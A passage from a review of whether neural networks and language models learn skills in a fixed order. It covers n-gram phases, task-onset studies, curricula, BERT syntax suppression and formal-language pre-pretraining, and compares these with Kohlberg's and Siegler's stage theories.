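At the height of the first phase, the three simple measures accounted for 86 to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. The third phase almost had to come last, because a change has to happen before it can slow down. The order of the first two is more informative, because nothing in the definitions prevents a model from learning common word pairs without first relying on the frequencies of single words. Edelman and colleagues came close to producing such a case. They trained transformers on sequences in which both tokens were about equally common, and the single-token stage nearly disappeared. In ordinary language, some words are thousands of times more common than others, and a model can use this fact in every sentence it sees, whereas any particular sequence of five words is rare.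 The order therefore probably comes from the text and the task of predicting it, as Michaelov and colleagues also conclude.

### Three architectures on the same text

Michaelov and colleagues also ran the most careful test of architecture, training a Pythia transformer, Mamba and RWKV with six seeds each. Mamba and RWKV summarise the text so far in a fixed amount of memory, while a transformer can access every earlier token. For each seed, the three architectures received the same text in the same order and used the same vocabulary. They were similar in size, with between 130 million and 169 million weights.

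From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of these models gave to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93, whatever their seeds or architectures. All three architectures passed through the same phases in the same order, at least for n-grams. Each seed again changed both the starting weights and the order of the training text.

The result covers only the beginning of training. Each run lasted 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or about 2 billion in all. The Pythia models had processed about that many tokens by step 1,000, when their multiple-choice accuracy was only beginning to rise. A high correlation is also easier to obtain than close agreement. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that both predict from word frequency will have a correlation near 1 even if one is far more confident than the other.

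The study provides weaker evidence about training text. Its models were trained on one of two English collections, the Pile or OpenWebText, and the phases appeared with both. But the models trained on OpenWebText also used a quarter as many tokens per step, and some had a different vocabulary and design. The two collections probably also have similar word frequencies, so comparing them shows little about whether the phases would appear with very different text.

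The phases generally came earlier in larger Pythia models, but later in the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes studied. Michaelov and colleagues left out one GPT-2 seed because the larger of its two models had a known fault. This is reasonable when the aim is to describe normal training, but it means we can't use the study to estimate how often training goes wrong.

### The order of 91 tasks

Claims about stages usually concern particular skills rather than broad trends such as relying on longer and longer sequences of words. The study by Liu and colleagues is the closest to a direct test of such claims, because it records an onset for each of its 91 tasks. The tasks range from copying a string of letters to multi-step arithmetic, and a model has to give the exact answer.

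The study lists nine models from four families:

- three Pythia models, with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights;
- three OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion;
- one newer OLMo-3 model, with 7 billion;
- Amber and Crystal, two models with 7 billion weights from the LLM360 project, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other with an emphasis on computer code.

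All the models learned copying and simple questions about pronouns early. Changing letters to capitals came next, followed by plurals and verb endings, then translation, and finally a long tail of harder tasks. When a task counted as learned at 80 per cent correct, the order of learning had an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models.

Nine models make only 36 pairs, but the table of correlations has 45 because it includes a tenth model, a Pythia with 2.8 billion weights. A later set of comparisons leaves that model out and has 36 pairs. The discrepancy has little effect on the result, since removing the tenth model from the table raises the average correlation only from 0.81 to 0.82. The later comparisons also cover between 93 and 107 tasks per pair, although the study describes 91.

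Models of similar size often agreed more closely than models from the same family. The OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights had a correlation of 0.92 with the Pythia model with 1.4 billion, but only 0.72 with the OLMo-2 model with 13 billion. The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the largest OLMo-2 and the smallest Pythia. Choshen and colleagues had found something similar with grammar, where models were most alike when they were about equally good. Amber and Crystal, which differ in training text but not in size, had a correlation of 0.87.

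Liu and colleagues didn't repeat any of these models with a new seed, so when two models have a correlation of 0.81, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from their design and how much would appear between two runs of the same design. They report less stable learning curves for the largest OLMo-2 and the largest Pythia than for the other models. Since two of the ten Pythia runs at 410 million weights were unstable, an unlucky seed could account for some of what looks like an effect of size.

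The study also found that tasks with similar internal representations had similar learning curves. For each task, Liu and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer. They then predicted each task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. For 26 tasks that combine simpler ones, the predictions accounted for 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. When they predicted from the simple tasks alone, the average error rose from about 10 percentage points to 24. Because each prediction used other curves from the same model, the result shows that related tasks develop together within a run, but not whether they would develop in the same order in another run.

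### Combined skills that came before their parts

Liu and colleagues built 38 of their tasks by chaining simpler ones. One is to write a verb's "-ing" form in capitals, so that "run" becomes "RUNNING". They expected models to learn a combined task no earlier than its components. This held in 54 of 76 comparisons. In the other 22 (29 per cent), models learned the combined task before one of its components (19 comparisons) or both (three).

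They do not explain what the 76 comparisons are. They planned to count every combination of a combined task, a component and a model, which would give at least 684. The number 76 is twice the number of combined tasks, but that doesn't show which models or thresholds the count covers.

Some of the 54 successes were probably automatic. Twelve of the 38 combined tasks require the model to write its answer backwards, and the models usually scored zero on these throughout training. A task that a model never learns can't be learned before its components. If these twelve tasks make up the same share of the 76 comparisons, they would account for 24 of the successes. That would leave 52 comparisons, and the combined task came first in 22 of them, or 42 per cent.

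This is a high rate of failure for what looks like a measurement sequence. Brainerd would have blamed the tests, in some cases with good reason. All three comparisons in which the combined task preceded both components involve finding a first letter. In the simple version, the model might see "the cat went up the tree" and have to answer "t". In the combined versions, it sees a single word. Finding the first letter of one word may be easier than finding that of a whole sentence, so the combined task doesn't contain the simple task as it was tested. Some of the combined tasks also allow shortcuts. A model asked for the first letter of the Spanish word for "hello" can copy the correct answer, "h", from the English word.

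The test may be faulty, or a model may have seen "RUNNING" in its training text often enough to produce it whole, without forming "running" and then capitalizing it. In the second case, Scandura's point about procedures would apply. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to disable the parts of a model that capitalize letters and test whether it could still write "RUNNING".

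### Why agreement depends on the threshold

The agreement between models also depends heavily on how Liu and colleagues define an onset. They compared four definitions across 36 pairs of models.

| Onset | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent correct | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80 per cent correct, three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
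| 80 per cent of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a model crosses an absolute threshold when it becomes able to do a task, perhaps because a circuit for the task has formed, and that models gain these abilities in the same order. A relative threshold depends on the model's best score, so they argue that a weak model may pass it too early and a strong one may never pass it.

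The first half of this argument is plausible, but the second can't be right under their own definition, because every model reaches half of its best score no later than it reaches the best score itself. They also write that their absolute thresholds are above chance for every task. This is true of the 80 per cent threshold but not the 50 per cent one, since several of the logic tasks have only two possible answers. With the lower threshold, all the models may seem to learn these tasks almost immediately, which would make the orders in which they learn tasks look more alike.

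Another explanation is that the tasks a model never learns all tie for last place under an absolute threshold. Under a relative threshold, nearly all of them get their own onsets, which can be close to random. For example, if a model's best score on a task is two correct answers out of 20, it can reach half that score with one lucky answer.

The ties could account for the whole difference. As an invented example, suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks and fail to learn the same 30. If their orders for the other 70 have a correlation of 0.5, the overall correlation is 0.82. Liu and colleagues do not report how many tasks each pair of models failed to learn. Unlearned tasks can also lower a correlation when only one model fails to learn them, which may be why the largest OLMo-2 and the smallest Pythia had the lowest correlation.

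Some of the published figures support this explanation. When a model eventually gets every question right, half of its best score is 50 per cent, so the two kinds of threshold give the same onset. The correlation between the OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights is 0.87 when the threshold is 50 per cent correct, but 0.56 when it is half of the best score. That drop can come only from tasks that at least one of the two models never fully mastered. For the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, the correlation drops only from 0.91 to 0.87. Perhaps this is because weak models of one family reach similar best scores, as Liu and colleagues' explanation would also suggest.

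Wide gaps between checkpoints also create ties among the tasks learned earliest. The study's checkpoints were meant to be about 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 checkpoints spread over the trillion tokens it covers for most models would be 50 billion apart. In the fifty smaller Pythia runs, most measures started to improve at about 2 billion tokens and had nearly levelled off by 20 billion. If larger models learn simple skills as quickly, they will already have passed the threshold on many tasks by the first checkpoint after training starts. These ties affect what a high correlation means, but they can't explain why relative thresholds give lower agreement, since both kinds of threshold used the same checkpoints.

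Suppose two models learn the same 20 tasks out of 100 by the first checkpoint, never learn another 30, and learn the remaining 50 in unrelated orders. Their correlation would be 0.87, slightly above the highest average in the table. The models would agree about which tasks are easy, intermediate and too hard, which is a real partial order. But one model's order for the 50 intermediate tasks would not help predict the other's. Liu and colleagues could measure how much this matters by recalculating the correlations for only the tasks that both models learned after the first checkpoint.

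### Which differences changed alone

Each of these studies varied several factors, some of which always changed together. The table lists the comparisons that came closest to varying one factor at a time.

| Difference | Closest comparison | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Nishida and colleagues, three runs | Which texts move the weights towards their final values | Highly consistent |
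| Data order | Nishida and colleagues, three runs | The same | Slightly less consistent |
| Size | Liu and colleagues, four Pythia models | Onsets of tasks | Correlations of 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Architecture | Michaelov and colleagues, three architectures with six seeds each | Predicted probabilities and their fit to n-grams | Same phases, correlations of at least 0.93 |
| Training text | Choshen and colleagues, four collections of text | Grammar scores | Less similar than across seeds, but increasingly alike |

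Only the comparison of model sizes is based on when separate skills first appear, and it has one run at each size. In the fifty Pythia runs, every new seed changed the starting weights and the batches together. The model families that Liu and colleagues compared differed in training text, design and amount of training, so a reversal in order between two families can't be traced to any one of these.

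The largest gap is that nobody has measured how often changing only the seed reverses the order in which a language model learns two skills. Researchers could test this by giving the 91 tasks to all ten seeds of the Pythia model with 410 million weights, which is in both Liu and colleagues' study and the set of fifty runs. Those runs saved a checkpoint about every 2 billion tokens, and more often at the start, which would separate many of the onsets that tie in the present data.

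## Whether curricula and altered data change the order

Some researchers have tried to change the order in which networks learn by rearranging the training examples, suppressing a structure during training, or training the network on something else first. Such an intervention may change only the speed of learning. It may also reverse two stages, remove a stage, or lead to a different end state, and several of these effects can occur together.

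Researchers need to know how much the order varies without intervention before they can tell whether an intervention has changed it. Some of the most detailed measurements come from image classifiers, although they measure the order in which networks learn individual pictures, not skills.

### The order in which image classifiers learn pictures

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained many copies of the same network with different starting weights and batches. After each epoch, they calculated the share of copies that classified each picture correctly.

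When 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, were trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, they came much closer to learning the pictures in the same order than in unrelated orders. Suppose each copy is 60 per cent accurate. If the copies learn in unrelated orders, about 16 of the 27 will get a typical picture right. If they learn in exactly the same order, all 27 will get the same 60 per cent of the pictures right and the other 40 per cent wrong. In the experiment, within a few epochs, either almost none or almost all of the copies classified most pictures correctly, and pictures moved from the first group to the second as training went on. The copies rarely misclassified a picture once they had learned it.

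The pattern also appeared on test images, among networks trained on different random subsets of a dataset, and among networks that classified programmers' questions by programming language.

To compare architectures, Hacohen and colleagues scored each picture by the share of networks that classified it correctly, averaged over all epochs, so pictures learned early scored high. The scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. ResNet-50's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of DenseNet, a similarly accurate network, and 0.87 with those of the older AlexNet, which gets 45 per cent of the pictures wrong compared with ResNet-50's 24 per cent. ResNet-50 first learned the pictures that AlexNet could learn and then learned others.

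Averages over 13 networks agree more closely than single networks do, because individual differences cancel out. If each network follows a shared order plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.99 between the groups implies about 0.88 between two single networks. If the scores also follow a bell curve, two such networks would put roughly one in six pairs of pictures in opposite orders, so their agreement is strong but the sequence of pictures is far from invariant.

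### Where the shared order disappears

Some pictures may be easier than others for any learner. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by changing the data and then the learner.

Hacohen and colleagues found three artificial cases in which copies of a network did not learn in the same order. In one, the networks had to sort striped patches into 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation. In another, they had to separate two largely overlapping clouds of points. In the third, the networks trained on real photographs with shuffled labels and memorised the false labels in different orders. The last two cases fit the theories of simple networks, in which the seed can determine the order when nothing in the data strongly favours one item over another. The researchers found no real dataset on which the shared order disappeared.

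AdaBoost is a different kind of learner, which combines many simple classifiers and has no neural network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the networks. When AdaBoost used features extracted by a trained image network, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05.

Difficulty therefore does not make every learner follow the networks' order. But AdaBoost gives extra weight to examples its earlier classifiers misclassified, so it differs from the networks in how it weights examples as well as in how it works. A non-neural learner that weighted all pictures equally would make a fairer comparison.

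### Easy-first, hard-first and random curricula

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tried to change the order in which networks learn images. They counted an image as learned at the first epoch from which the network classified it correctly for the rest of training. Across 142 combinations of architecture and training method, networks of the same family learned CIFAR-10 images in similar orders. The orders were less similar between convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, and fully connected networks.

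The researchers then ranked the pictures by how reliably networks classified them without training on them. An easy-first curriculum began with the easiest fifth of the pictures and added the rest after 80 per cent of training. A hard-first curriculum began with the hardest fifth, and a random curriculum began with a random fifth.

The easy-first curriculum left the usual order largely unchanged, while the hard-first curriculum made the networks learn harder pictures sooner. Wu and colleagues are inconsistent about the random curriculum, writing in one place that it did not change the order and in another that its order correlated less with the usual one.

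The hard-first curriculum did not guarantee the reversal. The "easy" pictures were those that networks can classify without training on them, so a network that had trained only on hard pictures might still have got the easy ones right first. However, the schedule also showed pictures in the first fifth at least five times as often as the others, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of order from that of repetition.

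Changing the order made little difference to the networks' final performance. Wu and colleagues tried 180 schedules for each type of curriculum, with three seeds per schedule. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but with so many attempts, some would do so by chance. No curriculum was significantly better than the best results from an equally large set of ordinary runs. Networks evidently don't have to learn the easy pictures first to reach their usual accuracy, though two networks with the same accuracy may get different pictures right.

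Easy-first training helped when training was very short or many labels were wrong. With 352 training steps instead of 17,600, both easy-first training and the random curriculum raised accuracy, so starting with a small set must account for part of the gain. When 20 or 60 per cent of the labels were wrong, the best schedules left out the mislabelled pictures throughout training, so the benefit came from excluding bad examples rather than from the order of the good ones.

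### Suppressing a syntactic structure

Rearranging pictures can show that an order is flexible, but not whether one development makes another possible. To test that, researchers have to prevent the first and see what happens to the second.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words in a text. During ordinary training, some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammatical links, such as that between a verb and its object. They measured how often the best head for each kind of link picked out the right word. In all three seeds this score rose steeply within a short period, and soon afterwards the model's accuracy rose on the 67 grammar tests that Choshen and colleagues had used. They took each rise to begin where the curve bent upwards most sharply, so they did not need a threshold.

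To control the structure, they added a term to the loss:

*L* = *L*₀ + λ Σ γ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

*L*₀ is the ordinary loss from predicting words, and the sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalises this attention and suppresses the structure, while a negative λ encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

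| Treatment of the structure | Loss from guessing words | Grammar tests correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure throughout training, neither of the two steep rises clearly appeared. The loss still dropped at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, so the model was learning something else. They think it was learning to use more distant words. Its guesses improved first when it had a long stretch of text, and later when it had a shorter one. Its attention also depended less on how close a word was.

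The effect of suppression depended on when it ended. When it ended after 3,000 steps, the structure appeared sooner than in ordinary training and rose more steeply. These models kept a small advantage at 100,000 steps, but it was no longer significant after longer training. When suppression lasted well beyond the drop at 6,000 steps, the structure came later and more weakly, and with still longer suppression it never rose steeply. Lifting the penalty during that drop gave the worst results.

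Brief suppression therefore changed the speed but not the order, while long suppression removed a stage and left a worse model. No matter how Chen and colleagues shifted the onset of the structure, the steep rise in grammar scores came after it.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, but their results support only a narrower claim, that the steep rise in grammar scores depends on the structure or on something closely connected with it. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the grammar tests. The ordinary model scored 24 points above that, and the suppressed model still scored 17 points above it. Chen and colleagues concede that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty may also have discouraged attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically linked words are often near each other.

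### Why a fixed order does not establish dependence

Chen and colleagues also examined 25 fully trained BERT models with different seeds. Models with more of the syntactic structure did no better on the grammar tests. A researcher who saw only this comparison might have concluded that the structure was unrelated to how well the models handle grammar.

A likely explanation is that grammar scores depend on the structure only up to a certain level, and all 25 models had reached it. In the models whose structure was encouraged, grammar scores started to rise steeply before the structure had finished forming. Conversely, a correlation wouldn't prove that either one affects the other, since favourable starting weights might improve both.

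The order of onsets has the same weakness. If A comes before B in every run, A may help B, as in a staircase function. It may also have no effect on B, as in the two-layer linear network, or hinder it, as counting single tokens seemed to do in the Markov chain experiments.

If stage A always comes before stage B, training with more seeds can't show whether B depends on A. Researchers have to prevent or delay A during training and record when B appears. If B appears at the usual time, it doesn't depend on A. If it appears early, A was delaying it. If it appears late or never, it probably depends on A, unless the intervention also damaged something else that B depends on.

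Researchers more often disable a part of a finished network. This can show whether the network now uses that part, which is what Scandura's question about procedures requires, but not whether the network needed it in order to learn. A finished network may fail without a part it never needed for learning, because other parts have since adapted to it. It may also have needed a skill during training that it no longer uses.

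*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that many training methods keep a running average of past gradients, so when the curriculum changes during training, the weights still move partly in response to the old data. Curriculum studies rarely separate this effect from the effect of the new examples. Researchers could do so by changing the curriculum while holding the stored averages fixed, or by changing the averages while keeping the curriculum the same.

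### Prerequisites that help in both directions

Researchers can also add practice in an early skill, rather than suppress it, and see whether a later skill then needs less data. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) counts skill A as a prerequisite of skill B if a model needs no more examples to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone. This standard is demanding because examples of A have to be about as useful for learning B as B's own examples.

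In one of their tests, a small language model read chains of statements such as *r* = 1, *y* = not *r*, *b* = not *y*, and had to give the value of one variable. The model learned the third variable in a chain in 35.9 per cent fewer training steps when it practised on the first three variables equally than when it practised only on the third. Since only a third of the mixed examples concerned the third variable, the model needed about 79 per cent fewer examples of that variable.

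On addition problems, the model learned the ones digit in 32 per cent fewer steps when half of its practice was on the tens digit, presumably because both tasks involve adding pairs of digits. This is surprising because the ones digit would seem to be the prerequisite: the tens digit of a sum can depend on a 1 carried from the ones, but the ones digit never depends on the tens digits.

A prerequisite in this sense need not come first. If two skills help each other, the definition gives no order. When Mayee Chen and colleagues divided one collection of instructions by type, they found 97.4 per cent of all possible prerequisite links, so nearly every pair helped in both directions. They found only 3.9 per cent of the links in a collection of legal texts divided by source, and 42.7 per cent in a collection divided into broader kinds of task.

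The researchers started from the hypothesis that language models, like people, learn skills in a natural order. Their experiments measure how much training on one skill reduces the data needed to learn another, so they are good evidence about the speed of learning. To test the hypothesis, the researchers would have to record when each skill first appears while a model trains on all of them together.

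### Learning a combination before its parts

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, did record which task networks learned first, and managed to reverse the order. The networks had to learn two simple tasks and a combination of them. One simple task was to raise a hidden number *a* to the power *x* and give the remainder after dividing by 59. The other was to do the same with a hidden number *b*. The combined task was to raise *b* to the power *a*ˣ and again give the remainder after dividing by 59. For example, if *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *x* = 2, then *a*ˣ is 4, 6⁴ is 1,296, and the remainder is 57.

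Each training sequence contained its own curriculum of 24 worked examples, first of the task with *a*, then of the task with *b*, then of the combination. The researchers varied the number of each type, but always gave the combined task a third of the weight in the loss.

| Examples in each sequence | Order of learning | Final method for the combined task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with *a*, 10 with *b*, 4 combined | Simple tasks, then the combination | Mostly builds on the simple tasks |
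| 4 with *a*, 4 with *b*, 16 combined | Combination (given many examples), then the simple tasks | A mixture of building on the simple tasks and learning from combined examples |

Like Liu and colleagues' language models, Lee and colleagues' networks could learn a combined task before its parts. With 16 combined examples in each sequence, a network could work out the combined rule directly from those examples. To test this, Lee and colleagues used one pair of hidden numbers for the simple examples and a different pair for the combined ones. Networks trained with only four combined examples per sequence failed completely. Those trained with 16 improved slightly as they saw more combined examples, so they did not rely only on the simple tasks.

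In both designs, a network still learned the simple tasks before it could answer the first combined question in a sequence, where it had not yet seen any combined examples. This is close to a measurement sequence, because the only information about *a* and *b* then comes from the simple examples. Whether the combination comes before or after its parts therefore depends on whether the test includes combined examples.

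The findings come from only two data seeds, but the difference between the designs is large. The evidence about the networks' methods is less direct, because Lee and colleagues mostly inferred those methods by checking whether a simple classifier could read intermediate results from the networks' internal activity. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the networks use those results.

### Formal languages before natural text

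Some researchers pre-pretrain a language model, which means training it on artificial sequences before any ordinary text. The sequences may be nested brackets such as ( [ ] ), interleaved brackets such as ( [ ) ], or steps in a logical proof. A model that learned something about structure early might later acquire language in a different order.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations and then on about 100 billion tokens of text. They compared it with a model trained only on the text and with two others that started on either brackets or simple procedures such as sorting. All four models reached about 80 per cent on the grammar tests within 10 to 25 billion tokens of text, and their scores stayed close afterwards. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, however, the model that started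 on logic finished with an average of 87.4 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the model trained only on text.

Cheng and colleagues report that pre-pretraining on logic saved 36 billion tokens in reaching an average of 80 per cent. The model trained only on text finished below 80 per cent, so if it ever reached that level, it must have fallen back afterwards. The choice of tasks also slightly favours pre-pretraining, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one pre-pretrained model had learned. This rule would exclude any task that the text-only model learned and the others did not.

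The uneven gains don't show whether the order changed. Suppose a model normally learns skill X after 40 billion tokens and skill Y after 50 billion. If early training makes it learn Y 20 billion tokens sooner but doesn't affect X, the order reverses. Average accuracies can't reveal this. Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 400 million tokens, so they could compare when the four models began to learn each of the 17 tasks. After training on all the text, the model that began with logic still differed from the text-only model in the activity of its middle layers.

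Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested larger models, with up to 7 billion weights. They found no consistent link between a model's gains on general tests and its grammar scores, although earlier researchers had proposed that brackets teach a model something about grammar. This agrees with the nearly identical grammar curves in the logic study. The models gained only from artificial tasks that made them better at retrieving words from much earlier in the text. Any advantage from early training may lie in using distant context, which BERT also seemed to learn when Chen and colleagues suppressed its syntactic structure.

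Yamaguchi and colleagues guarded against two other explanations. They cleared the stored averages of past gradients before the models started on text, so only the weights carried over. They also gave some models an equally long warm-up on ordinary text, which made little difference. With interleaved brackets, average scores rose by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training text. In models with 3 billion weights, the early training saved at least 21 billion tokens.

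### Gains that come and go with the seed

Nearly all of those results come from one run per setting. Yamaguchi and colleagues called a gain stable if it was large compared with the fluctuation between checkpoints, but checkpoints from one run can't show how much the result would change with another seed.

In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) measured, for each run, whether starting with brackets let the model reach a given loss with less text. They used four bracket languages, six natural languages and two tokenizers, and their smallest models covered all 48 combinations. They trained models with three seeds in every setting.

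| Natural language | Faster in all three runs | Mixed | Slower in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Czech | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Danish | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Dutch | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Finnish | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Albanian | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 22 | 6 |

If brackets had no effect and each run were equally likely to be faster or slower, about 6 combinations would be faster in all three runs, 6 would be slower in all three, and 36 would be mixed. Instead, 20 were faster in all three, which suggests a real benefit, although runs that share a comparison model are not fully independent. The benefit is much less reliable outside English, where only 13 of 40 combinations were faster in all three runs, so testing only English would have made the method look far more reliable.

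The tokenizer also made a difference, with 15 of 24 combinations consistently faster using Meta's Llama tokenizer, compared with 5 of 24 using Google's Gemma tokenizer. The Gemma tokenizer splits the numbers that stand for brackets into separate digits, so the models received the same brackets in a different form. One setting, 128 kinds of nested bracket with the Llama tokenizer, helped in every run and every language.

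The studies disagree partly because they trained models for different lengths of time. Riazhskykh and colleagues used fewer than three tokens per weight, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' longest run with a 3-billion-weight model used about 33. Longer training might make the gains more stable, but only repeated runs could establish this. A new seed can turn a gain in speed into a loss, so researchers testing whether the early training changes the order of skills will also need several seeds with and without it.

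### What each intervention changed

| Intervention | Order | Speed | Skipped stage | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pictures first | Much the same | Higher accuracy when training is very short | None reported | Same accuracy after long training |
| Hard pictures first | Reversed for many pictures | No benefit | None reported | Same accuracy after long training |
| Brief suppression of syntactic attention | Same | Structure forms earlier | None | Similar scores |
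| Suppression throughout training | No comparison possible | Drop in loss comes earlier | Syntactic structure and the steep rise in grammar scores | Higher loss, lower grammar scores |
| Practice in related skills | Not measured | Faster in many cases | Not measured | Lower loss for the same amount of training |
| More combined examples in each sequence | Combination before its parts | Not compared | None | Mixed method |
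| Formal data before text | Not measured | Faster in some runs, slower in others | Not measured | Different internal activity after logic |

In the two clear reversals, what networks usually learn later did not depend on what they usually learn first. They could learn hard pictures without first concentrating on easy ones, and they could learn the combined rule from combined examples. But when Chen and colleagues blocked a structure that the next development seemed to need, that development disappeared instead of coming first.

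## What a reversed or skipped stage implies

In the experiments described so far, some networks learned two things in the reverse of the usual order, and some never showed a stage that others did. Psychologists found both kinds of exception decades ago, most famously in Lawrence Kohlberg's work on moral reasoning.

### Exceptions to Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg, a follower of Piaget, told people short stories about moral conflicts and asked what the characters should do. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that might save his dying wife, so he steals it. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their verdicts. At stage 1, children think about authority and punishment, and at stage 2, about self-interest and fair exchange. People at stage 3 judge by good motives towards those close to them, and at stage 4 by the laws that hold society together. At stage 5 they ask what rights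 and procedures a good society needs. Kohlberg held that people may stop at any stage but never skip one or go back.

*Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the first two major longitudinal studies of the stages, which interviewed the same teenagers every three years. Most stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but some seemed to have skipped a stage and others had regressed. Kohlberg responded by revising his scoring method and, to some extent, his stage definitions. He already thought that his first scoring manual relied too much on the content of people's answers and too little on their reasoning.

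A theorist who changes the scoring after seeing exceptions may only be hiding them. Kohlberg's group sensibly guarded against this by developing the new manual on seven boys from his original Chicago sample and testing the sequence on the other 51. Colby and colleagues published the results in *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983). The 58 boys were 10, 13 or 16 at the first interview, and the researchers reinterviewed them every three or four years for 20 years. Among the 51, nobody skipped a stage and three boys (about 6 per cent) showed signs of regression. Four other studies gave similar results, although two found more regression, up to 15 per cent.

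None of the 51 boys skipped a stage, but the true rate of skipping could still be as high as about 6 per cent. The long gaps between interviews make the result more impressive, because a boy who went through a stage in two years could easily have appeared to skip it. However, the new scoring changed the sequence as well as measuring it better. Under the old scoring, stage 4 was dominant by age 16, but under the new scoring it became dominant only when the boys were in their twenties and thirties. Kohlberg also stopped scoring a sixth stage, which he had defined by universal principles of justice. The sequence supported by the 1983 results was therefore somewhat different from the one that earlier studies had cast doubt on.

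Stage theorists usually attribute the remaining regressions to measurement error. *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* says that people's reasoning moves only up, never down, "within test accuracy limits". Psychologists can find out how often error alone lowers a score by interviewing people twice within a few weeks, too short a time for much development. Error alone should lower fewer people's scores over several years than over a few weeks, because most people advance over several years and an error has to outweigh that advance to lower their score. If just as many people score lower after several years as after a few weeks, this therefore doesn't show that error explains all the regressions.

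Suppose an interview gives the right stage 80 per cent of the time, one stage too high 10 per cent of the time, and one stage too low 10 per cent of the time. If nobody develops between two interviews, 17 per cent of people will score lower at the second. If everybody advances by one stage, only 1 per cent will. Interview error could therefore account for a regression rate of 15 per cent in the first group, but that rate would be far too high for error alone to explain in the second.

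### A regression produced by the scale

Some regressions come from how a researcher divides development into stages. Minnameier (2003), in *Measuring Moral Progress*, re-examined interviews from a six-year study of 174 German insurance apprentices. He focused on two who had clearly changed and scored each of them on Kohlberg's stages and on his own 27-stage scale.

| Yearly interview | Peter, Kohlberg's scale | Peter, Minnameier's scale | John, Kohlberg's scale | John, Minnameier's scale |
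|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4½ | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 4½ | 13 | – | – |
| 6 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 16 |

Both apprentices fall back from 4½ to 4 on Kohlberg's scale but go up one stage on Minnameier's at the same moment. They fall on Kohlberg's scale because its stage 4 covers two kinds of reasoning that Minnameier separates, one that comes before 4½ and one after it.

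This is weak evidence for Minnameier's theory. He chose the two cases, scored them using his own theory, and counted each person's highest stage as the true one. A researcher who can split stages after seeing the data can also reinterpret almost any regression as progress. But the table shows how a coarse scale can produce a reversal, as a coarse definition of retrieval did for Park and colleagues' Markov-chain networks.

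### Overlapping waves and branching pathways

Robert Siegler's four balance-scale rules looked much like stages, but he later argued against picturing development as a staircase. His book *Emerging Minds*, quoted in Time's *Learning Doesn't Progress the Way You Think It Does*, describes a "gradual ebbing and flowing of the frequencies of alternative ways of thinking". A child of any age has several strategies for a problem, and with experience relies more on the advanced ones, drops some old ones and discovers new ones. Siegler called this pattern overlapping waves. According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, he thought the staircase was a statistical artifact, produced when researchers remove the variation in children's strategies to find the thinking typical of each age.

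On this view, a child who recalls 3 × 4 from memory on Monday and adds three fours on Tuesday has not regressed. Strategies can still follow an order, but the researcher has to specify whether it is the order in which they first appear or the order in which they become most common. The two can differ, since a child might recall 2 × 2 before learning to multiply by repeated addition, then use repeated addition for most problems for a year before recall takes over.

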